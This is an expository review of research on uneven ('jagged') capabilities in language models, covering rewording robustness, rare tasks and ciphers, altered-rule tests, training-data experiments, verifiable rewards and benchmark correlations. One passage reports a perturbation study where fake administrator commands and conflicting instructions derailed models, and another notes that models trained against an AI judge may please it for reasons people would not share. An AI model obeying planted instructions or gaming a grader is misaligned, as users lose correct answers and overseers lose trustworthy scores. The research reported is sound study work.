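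The persistent failures don't look like missing skills either, because a model that fails one prompt usually solves the others in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. If Gemini 4 Carbon lacked a whole skill, such as counting, failing one prompt in a family would strongly predict failing the rest. Its pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%, so if failures were independent across the four prompts, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual score was 80.5%, only slightly higher, so solving one version of a problem only weakly predicts whether the model will solve the next.

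Different models often fail the same version. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Across all 18, models failed that variant on 78 of 108 attempts and the other three prompts on 11 of 324. The team had checked that the variant was clear and had the same logic as the others, so something in its details must make it harder for models. Overlapping or partly hidden objects are one recurring cause, involved in 16% of failures. In such cases the model has the skill within limits that don't match the categories people would use to group the problems. Someone who tested only the seed could easily miss these limits.

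### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known argument that rewording exposes a missing ability. The team, based mostly at Apple, took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled the blanks in 50 ways to make 50 test sets of 100 problems each. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, the drop was negligible.

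A second test added details that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were probably matching patterns from their training data and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

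Later work weakened the first part of this evidence. The team had been struck by how much a model's accuracy varied between the 50 sets, by about 15 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that chance alone produces variation of this size. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%. If it had exactly that chance of success on every question, its best and worst sets would typically differ by about 17 points.

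The new versions were also harder in at least one case. An original problem involved 62 toys, but its template generated totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that errors in adding and subtracting these larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points, even if it set up every calculation correctly. The model's overall score dropped by 5.9 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new versions were larger across the whole dataset. They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and larger numbers explained the change in four of them. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since there were only 100 original problems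 to compare with. But the claim that models in general did worse on new versions was too strong.

Arithmetic slips can't be the whole explanation, though. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) compared a model's step-by-step answers in words with programs the same model wrote, which left the arithmetic to a computer. The programs were the least robust to new names and numbers. When the model misread a problem, its program carried out the wrong calculation, but the model sometimes still reached the right answer when it reasoned in words.

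### Reruns on newer models

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, repeated the test that adds irrelevant details to questions, using GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the rerun used new ones written by Opus 4.6. The models' accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant, and only 117 of 945 passed. One rejected detail was that a later review had changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could reasonably change the total. Accuracy on the remaining questions fell by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

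This result has more to do with ambiguous questions than with progress, because the drop also disappeared for the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024. The post nevertheless presents it as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. The result's weak point is the filter, because a second AI judge passed 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for the first, and either judge may have kept mainly the questions that models find clear. Ambiguity also doesn't explain the kiwi error well, since smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

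Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 school problems, using seven kinds of change at up to five levels each. The study tested o4-mini, which reasons before answering, and the less specialised Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and odd formatting well. GPT-4o mini did badly when the problem came with extra text, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had no trouble with it.

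All four models failed badly on two kinds of change. The first added instructions that conflicted with the problem, ranging from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. At some level of pressure, every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal value. It is debatable whether this is a failure of reasoning, because a model that follows a late instruction may be doing what it was trained to do. The second change gave the problem an impossible premise, and the failures here are harder to excuse. The models usually calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, though they reliably noticed when a problem left out necessary information.

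Newer models can still be very sensitive to particular changes, and a model's robustness to one kind of change is a poor guide to its robustness to another. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, some of which distorted the order and layout of the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that lost at most two points when truly irrelevant details were added to school arithmetic problems. Some open models dropped to zero on the distorted text, but all the models handled changes of wording fairly well.

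*GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of the problems for each test, which makes it harder for developers to train on them in advance. It keeps each problem's final answer the same, so nobody has to work out the answers again.

Models now answer a familiar question in place of the actual one less often, but they still do it. In 8% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, a model either accepted a false premise or gave the solution to a well-known puzzle even though the prompt had changed its key detail.

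## Experiments on the causes of unevenness

If a prompt changes the key detail of a well-known puzzle and a model still gives the original solution, the model seems to be relying on what was common in its training text. To test an explanation like this, researchers need to change one thing and keep the rest the same. Some change the task, for example by making it rarer without making it harder. Others change the training, which gives better evidence about causes. They use small models because retraining a leading model for every comparison would cost far too much.

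### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that training on next-word prediction should affect how models perform even on unrelated tasks. They expected models to do better on tasks that are common on the internet and on items whose correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when a fixed procedure determines the answer and likelihood shouldn't matter.

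Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are far more common than the others in C4, a large collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online message boards conventionally use 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2 and below 3% with each of the other shifts, although every prompt named the shift and included an example.

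One sentence, with a shift of 12, should have come out as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words of its answer have the right lengths, and the rest is fluent English. This fits the team's explanation that a model uncertain about the answer falls back on likely text.

| What varied | More common case | GPT-4 (%) | Less common case | GPT-4 (%) |
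|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift of 1 | 82 | Decode a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin | 39 | Translate into "Boar Etruscan" | 13 |
| Answer | Decode a cipher into an ordinary sentence | 51 | Decode it into an unlikely string of words | 13 |
| Answer | Reverse words to give an ordinary sentence | 97 | Reverse words to give an unlikely string | 53 |
| Input | Encode an ordinary sentence | 21 | Encode an unlikely string of words | 11 |

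The cleanest comparison uses Pig Latin, which moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The team invented Boar Etruscan, which does the same but adds "-uv". The two rules are equally complex, but only Pig Latin appears on the internet.

McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but not the training. Because GPT-4's training data is undisclosed, they used C4 in its place, and the match is imperfect. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

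OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons at length before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did about as well on the rare versions of five tasks as on the common ones. Its scores were so high that a difference might not have shown, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. On ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but did better on 13 when the answer was not.

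o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second kind. A reasoning model can apparently make up for unfamiliarity by reasoning longer, at least until the task gets hard. o1's accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

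Better instructions can partly make up for missing practice. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method for generating instructions, mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025. The method improved decoding more for rare shifts than for common ones, possibly because the instructions covered what to do when counting runs past the end of the alphabet.

### Rare programming languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) looked for a similar effect in newer models. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 programming problems in two ordinary languages and five deliberately strange ones. For example, Brainfuck has only eight commands, a Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play.

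The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the strange languages, the best score was 11.2%, and nearly all the solved problems came from the easiest of four difficulty levels. The prompts included documentation for the language, and adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to both rarity and difficulty, and their own figures suggest that rarity is not the whole story.

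| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score with any prompting method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

Rarity alone does not explain the scores. Brainfuck is the most common of the languages tested and Shakespeare the rarest, but models did best on Befunge-98 and failed every problem in Whitespace, which has more projects than Befunge-98. The paper nevertheless groups Befunge-98 with Brainfuck as the better-represented languages.

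The results depend heavily on the test setup. A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, tested coding agents, which are models that can write programs, run them and use the results, on four of these languages. GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Metaprogramming means writing a program that produces another program, such as Python that outputs Brainfuck. This lets a strong model get around its unfamiliarity with a language, but a weaker one may not manage it. Kimi K2.5, which was also in the original test, solved only 11.3%.

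### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Another approach is to change one rule of a task that models know well. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 36 = 61. In base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits add up to 62. Someone who understands addition can adapt to the new rule, unlike someone who has only memorised sums.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used this method on 11 tasks. It tested GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Separate questions checked whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually had, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in performance.

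The models still did better than chance in most cases, which suggests they had learned some of the general procedure as well as the familiar answers. A drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because most people would make more mistakes in base 9 too.

Small models have shown the same pattern more recently. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. With rules that contradicted known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion. The paper's explanation is that the models recited what they had memorised instead of applying the new rule.

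The evidence on leading models is less direct. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them to trace the consequences of imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences often follow stable mechanisms. These scores don't show how much the altered premise itself lowers performance, because tracing the long-run effects of a real event would also be hard. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games shows that by September 2026, a model could work out and use at least some unfamiliar rules.

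### Changing the training data

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) removed the uncertainty about training data by building a small language model from scratch and training it only on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A conventional program first solved a million random boards. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence, with 16 symbols for the starting board, one symbol for each move and a full stop at the end, and trained the model to predict the next symbol.

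The trained model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 boards, it made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right answer was to stop immediately. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

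The reason is that random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would most likely include none. Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, so the model was trained on the last move about a million times, but only after a long series of other moves.

This is a clear case of a model that can do a hard task but fails at an easier version, as the "ability inversion" claim describes. People find the easy boards easy because they need few moves, but the model struggles with them because random sampling almost never produces them. The experiment shows that the choice of training examples alone can cause such gaps. It doesn't predict which easy tasks a commercial model will fail, because an LLM learns from far more varied text.

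Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied how common a task was in training. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem combines a chain of calculations with a setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so the same calculations can appear in different settings.

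One experiment trained models on problems in two settings. Problems in the first setting required 2 to 20 calculations, while those in the second required only 2. The team varied how much of the training data came from the second setting. It then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems from each setting and up to 20 calculations per problem.

The models failed to transfer their skill to the second setting when it had made up none or only 0.1% of the original data, but at 1% they succeeded even on the problems with 20 calculations. The team measured success by pass@128 and also required the intermediate steps to be correct.

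This is the best evidence that rarity itself causes gaps, because the team controlled it directly. It also suggests that a little exposure helps a lot. If large models behave similarly, later training should be able to fix weaknesses on tasks that are merely uncommon, and the gaps that remain should be on tasks that were almost absent from the original training data. But these models had just 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic problems.

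### Rewards that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is trained to give more of the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for many mathematics problems, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the correct one. The program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, but it lets a model practise on huge numbers of problems without anyone marking them. There is no such check for a research plan or a philosophical argument, so one would expect models to improve faster at mathematics and programming.

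Recent results fit this expectation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses to track AI progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

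In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite their own test, in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

The gap seems real, but these results don't show that checkable rewards caused it, because open-ended tasks also tend to take longer and people often disagree about what a good answer is. Showing that the gap is growing would require repeated measurements of both kinds of task on comparable scales, and a set of rejected papers provides a measurement at only one time.

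*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It trained the same model in four ways, using either automatic checks or a reward model (a separate model that scores answers). MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training problems | Source of the reward | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | – | 71.6 |
| Mathematics | Automatic check | 79.8 |
| Web questions | Automatic check | 77.6 |
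| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 |

Training on chat without an answer key improved mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. The differences among the four trained models are small enough to be due to chance. Training on mathematics also raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24.4 points, although the training problems included almost no programming, and chat training raised it by 23.8 points.

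The model in this experiment therefore did not need automatic checks to improve on checkable tasks, and progress on one such task spread to others. The quality of its open-ended answers, however, depended on how the researchers had trained it. So the difference between the two kinds of task may be due less to how well checkable rewards work than to how specific the training for open-ended tasks must be.

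The gains may have spread so easily because the original model already had much of the ability. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their small models, where reinforcement learning on problems no harder than the original training data raised first-try success but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on slightly harder problems did raise pass@128 on tasks beyond the original range. In *Where and What to Reward?*, however, three of the trained models stayed ahead of the original on competition problems even with 32 attempts per problem, so the training probably did more than make them more consistent.

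Models can also be trained with rewards on open-ended tasks that have no automatic check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) replaced the automatic check with an LLM that reasons about an answer before grading it. This worked better than automatic checks or standard training on human preferences, both for mathematics and physics and for open-ended requests. But the two open-ended benchmarks it names, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, also use a language model as the grader. A model trained to satisfy one AI judge may do well with another for reasons that people wouldn't share. If models are poor judges of philosophical arguments, as METR found, rewards from them may not help much in philosophy.

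### A formal theory of limited training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, propose a more general cause. Training is finite, and it pushes some abilities forward more than others. Their theory treats each capability *i* as a score that depends on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the model's errors. If *p*ᵢ is the rate at which that step improves capability *i*, the capability's share of the step is:

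*E*ᵢ = |*p*ᵢ| / (|*p*₁| + |*p*₂| + … + |*p*ₘ|)

The shares of all *m* capabilities add up to 1. Jaggedness is the variance of the capabilities' total gains *G*ᵢ over the whole of training:

*J* = average of (*G*ᵢ − average gain)²

The training budget *B* is the sum of the sizes of all the steps. Dividing each step according to the shares gives every capability a weight *W*ᵢ, and these weights add up to *B*. Under the trade-off theorem, apart from small errors, each capability gains at least *αW*ᵢ and all of them together gain at most *βB*, where *α* and *β* are constants. If programming gets more weight and the budget stays the same, the other capabilities get less, so their guaranteed minimum gain falls.

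The theorem assumes that capabilities change smoothly as the parameters change, that no step harms any of the capabilities under study, and that the gain from a given share stays within fixed limits. Shu and Wei add that capabilities can be coupled, so that a step aimed at one also helps or harms another.

The trade-off is weaker than it sounds because it concerns guaranteed minimums, not actual gains. Shares always add up to 100%, even when a step improves every ability. A step that greatly improves both mathematics and programming gives each a share of 50%, and so does a step that barely improves either. The large programming gains from mathematics training show that one ability can improve without making another worse.

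Their other main theorem, that uneven weights must produce uneven gains, doesn't follow from the assumptions. Suppose training has two halves, each with a budget of 1. In the first half, capabilities A and B get 80% and 20% of the weight, and the total gain is 1. In the second half, they get 40% and 60%, and the total gain is 3. A gains 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 and B gains 0.2 + 1.8 = 2, so the gains are equal even though A received 60% of the total weight. The theorem would hold if the same budget always produced the same total gain.

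Shu and Wei illustrate the theory with a simple linear example and leave experiments on trained models to future work. They offer testable predictions, for example that uneven shares early in training should predict later jaggedness better than model size does, and that adding a training goal for a neglected capability should revive it. They acknowledge that there is no unique way to choose the capabilities, and a different choice would give a different *J*.

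### Limits on what the model receives

Some failures at spelling puzzles and ciphers may come from tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, which happens before the model does any reasoning. An LLM receives a number for each token instead of its letters.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested whether models have access to the letters within a token by having them spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right and GPT-4 got 99.9%, so the models had access to the letters. The team also made its unlikely sentences by swapping in words with the same number of letters and tokens and then shuffling them, so longer answers can't explain why GPT-4 did worse on these sentences. Sharma and Chopra also ruled out tokenisation as the reason models failed at Whitespace. Tokenisation could still make letter tasks harder, since spelling one word is much simpler than changing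 every letter in a sentence.

Models often fail on problems with pictures, but the cause is less certain. Visual errors account for most wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, according to a model that assigned the causes after the fact. A stronger test would present the same problem once as a picture and once as an exact description. ARC Prize ran a similar test of memory, using GPT-6 Astra in two setups, one of which preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

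### How well each cause has been tested

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity in the training data | The training data (Zhang and colleagues) | Intervention, in small models only |
| Rarity of the task or answer | The question (McCoy and colleagues) | Controlled comparison, with training frequency estimated from web text |
| Reliance on familiar rules | The rule (*Reasoning or Reciting?*) | Intervention on the task; the reason for the drop is uncertain |
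| Checkable rewards | The reward and the training problems (*Where and What to Reward?*) | Intervention, with wide transfer between checkable tasks |
| Limited training budget | Nothing (Shu and Wei) | Mathematical argument |
| Tokenisation | The words in the test (McCoy and colleagues) | Checks that count against it as the main cause |
| Poor visual perception | Nothing | Classification of errors |

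Developers' priorities probably matter too, though the evidence for that comes from correlations between benchmark scores.

In The Yale Review, Mitchell makes the broadest claim, that jaggedness arguably results from training neural networks to mimic human language. People learn by acting on the world and seeking out information, while a model passively predicts text. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Bhatia's puzzle supports part of it, because a model that only imitated solutions failed where it had nothing to imitate. But o1 nearly closed the gap on several rare tasks after training that went beyond imitation, and GPT-5.4 solved almost every problem in the strange programming languages once it could run code. Both models were first trained to predict text, so starting that way doesn't determine how uneven a finished system will be.

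## Correlations across models and benchmarks

In comparisons of many models on many benchmarks, the models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. This is compatible with the evidence that ability is uneven, because the correlation is measured across models, while unevenness is a difference between tasks within one model.

### How correlation can coexist with unevenness

Suppose three models take four tasks, each with scores from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

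| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Gap between best and worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 95 | 30 | 65 |

Model C beats model B on all four tasks, and B beats model A on all four. A rank correlation measures how similar the models' rankings are on two tasks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A correlation matrix is a square table of these correlations for every pair of tasks. Four tasks make six pairs, and all six have a rank correlation of 1 here because the ranking is the same on every task.

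Every profile in the table is still uneven, and the best model has the widest gap between tasks. If people averaged 60 on each task, C would beat them on the first three but score only 30 on the fourth, so its users would be right to call it jagged.

The more common Pearson correlation also takes into account how far apart the scores are, but it doesn't detect this unevenness either. It subtracts each task's average from the scores on that task, which hides that all three models score low on Task 4. High correlations therefore show that the models' profiles have similar shapes, but those profiles can still be uneven.

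Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises a correlation matrix. Researchers usually first rescale each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Its share of the variance is the fraction of the total variation between models that it accounts for. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variation, and it is uncorrelated with the first.

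If all pairs among *K* benchmarks have the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in their scores. In the invented table, it explains more than 99%. Factor analysis, a related method, treats each score as a combination of a few unobserved abilities and something specific to that benchmark. When one component or factor dominates, researchers call it a general factor.

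*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a method for predicting models' scores on benchmarks they have not been run on. It predicts each score by adding an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark, and a correction for how that model departs from the pattern on that benchmark. This separates the unevenness that all models share, which is in the benchmark offsets and does not affect correlations, from the unevenness peculiar to a model, which is in the corrections and lowers correlations.

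### Evidence for a general factor

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's mathematics score predicts its coding score almost as well as it predicts its score on another mathematics test. One passage on Epoch's page swaps the last two figures, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* confirms the order given here.

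Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.8 or more by chance about 7% of the time. The median correlation over many pairs is therefore more reliable than the correlation for any single pair.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30. A model that scored high on this component was therefore good at nearly everything, from PhD-level science questions to programming.

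The second component was much weaker. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and negative weights to two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". The component was only slightly larger than the second component of random data, so the pattern might be a coincidence. Epoch takes the pattern seriously because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

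Missing scores are a weakness of this analysis. Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks, so Epoch filled the gaps using the five nearest neighbours in the data. This assumes that similar scores on some benchmarks mean similar scores on others, which is partly what the analysis is meant to test.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark's correlation with the factor (its loading) was above 0.76.

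The same pattern appears in creative work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, and one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It could still reflect general capability, which includes much more than fluid reasoning.

### A general factor and unevenness in the same models

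Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the solver picks the piece that completes a pattern. In a test of spatial working memory, the solver searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes known to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver must infer a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. The team made text and image versions of each test and showed the models their earlier moves, so the models did not have to remember them.

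The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, so the new tests appear to measure mostly the same general factor.

Compared with people, the models performed very unevenly. The best ones matched or exceeded people on the text versions of all three tests, but models generally did much worse with images. People did better with images on the matrices, getting 81% correct on the image version and about 44% on the text version. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which test conditions were hard for people and for models. The pattern of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with people's about as well as people's patterns correlated with one another. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative, so some of them did relatively better where people struggled.

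These results also suggest that one reason models fail at picture problems is that they misread the picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one image version of the box search and 0.99 when the team added a text description of the same information, so it could evidently do the search once it had the information in words. However, adding text rarely closed the gap between images and text completely, so misreading may not be the only problem.

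Scores on the image matrices did not follow the general factor. They correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average, but 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, the grid-puzzle test. This could mean that abstract visual reasoning is a separate ability. However, the first correlation is based on ten models and is compatible with a true value as high as 0.68, and the second is based on only six.

### Old and new models in the same table

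In a table that contains both old and new models, two abilities can correlate strongly even if neither causes the other, because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15, because older children know more words and run faster.

The effect can be very large. Suppose two generations have five models each, and every new model beats every old one on both of two benchmarks. Even if the two benchmarks' rankings were uncorrelated within each generation, the rank correlation over all ten models would be 0.76, slightly higher than Epoch's median.

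Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested can affect how strongly benchmarks correlate. METR's Time Horizons measures how long a task a model can complete, and Epoch's data for it runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart in ability will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

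In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. His data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in intelligence tests for people.

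He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. He analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. The general factor in these data is therefore not merely the result of newer models being better. However, a straight line may not remove all of the effect of time, because progress was not perfectly steady.

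Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise instead of all relying on larger models and more data. But each period had only seven models. The later models were also closer together in ability, and scores on several benchmarks were nearing the maximum. Both would lower correlations even if nobody had specialised. For the period after September 2024, only four models had the necessary scores, and Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for a statistical test.

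His claim that models trade one ability for another is weaker still. He bases it on the correlations that remained after he removed the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing a component that weights all five benchmarks almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a model that is above its expected score on one benchmark must be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and PhD-level science is more informative, because it suggests that the two have something in common beyond the general factor.

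### Model size

Newer models have often been larger, so size may explain part of the general factor. Kearns (2025) examined this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns used results on 19 subtasks of a reasoning benchmark from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models.

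The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two subtasks that both involve remembering details from a list, and the lowest was 0.11. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between subtasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. This factor was moderately related to model size, and Kearns regards it as largely a proxy for size. The thesis proposes a factor model that takes size into account and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom and top of the scale. This method found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variance, and a third that accounted for 14%.

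The S-shaped curve, not the adjustment for size, caused the dominant general factor to split up. When the thesis applied the curve without adjusting for size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. A straight-line method can make one factor look stronger than it is, or split it, depending on how it treats scores near the ends of the scale.

The choice of tests also affects how many factors a study finds. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another found only one. It argues that such studies disagree because nobody has yet established which tests would cover the relevant abilities of AI, a task that took psychologists decades for people.

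### Whole benchmarks and single questions

The general factor becomes much weaker when researchers analyze individual test items instead of whole benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They tested eight models on 6,627 items from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per item. They ran each model in two test setups, one common to all models and one made by the model's developer. The resulting 16 combinations of model and setup have no missing scores, unlike Epoch's data.

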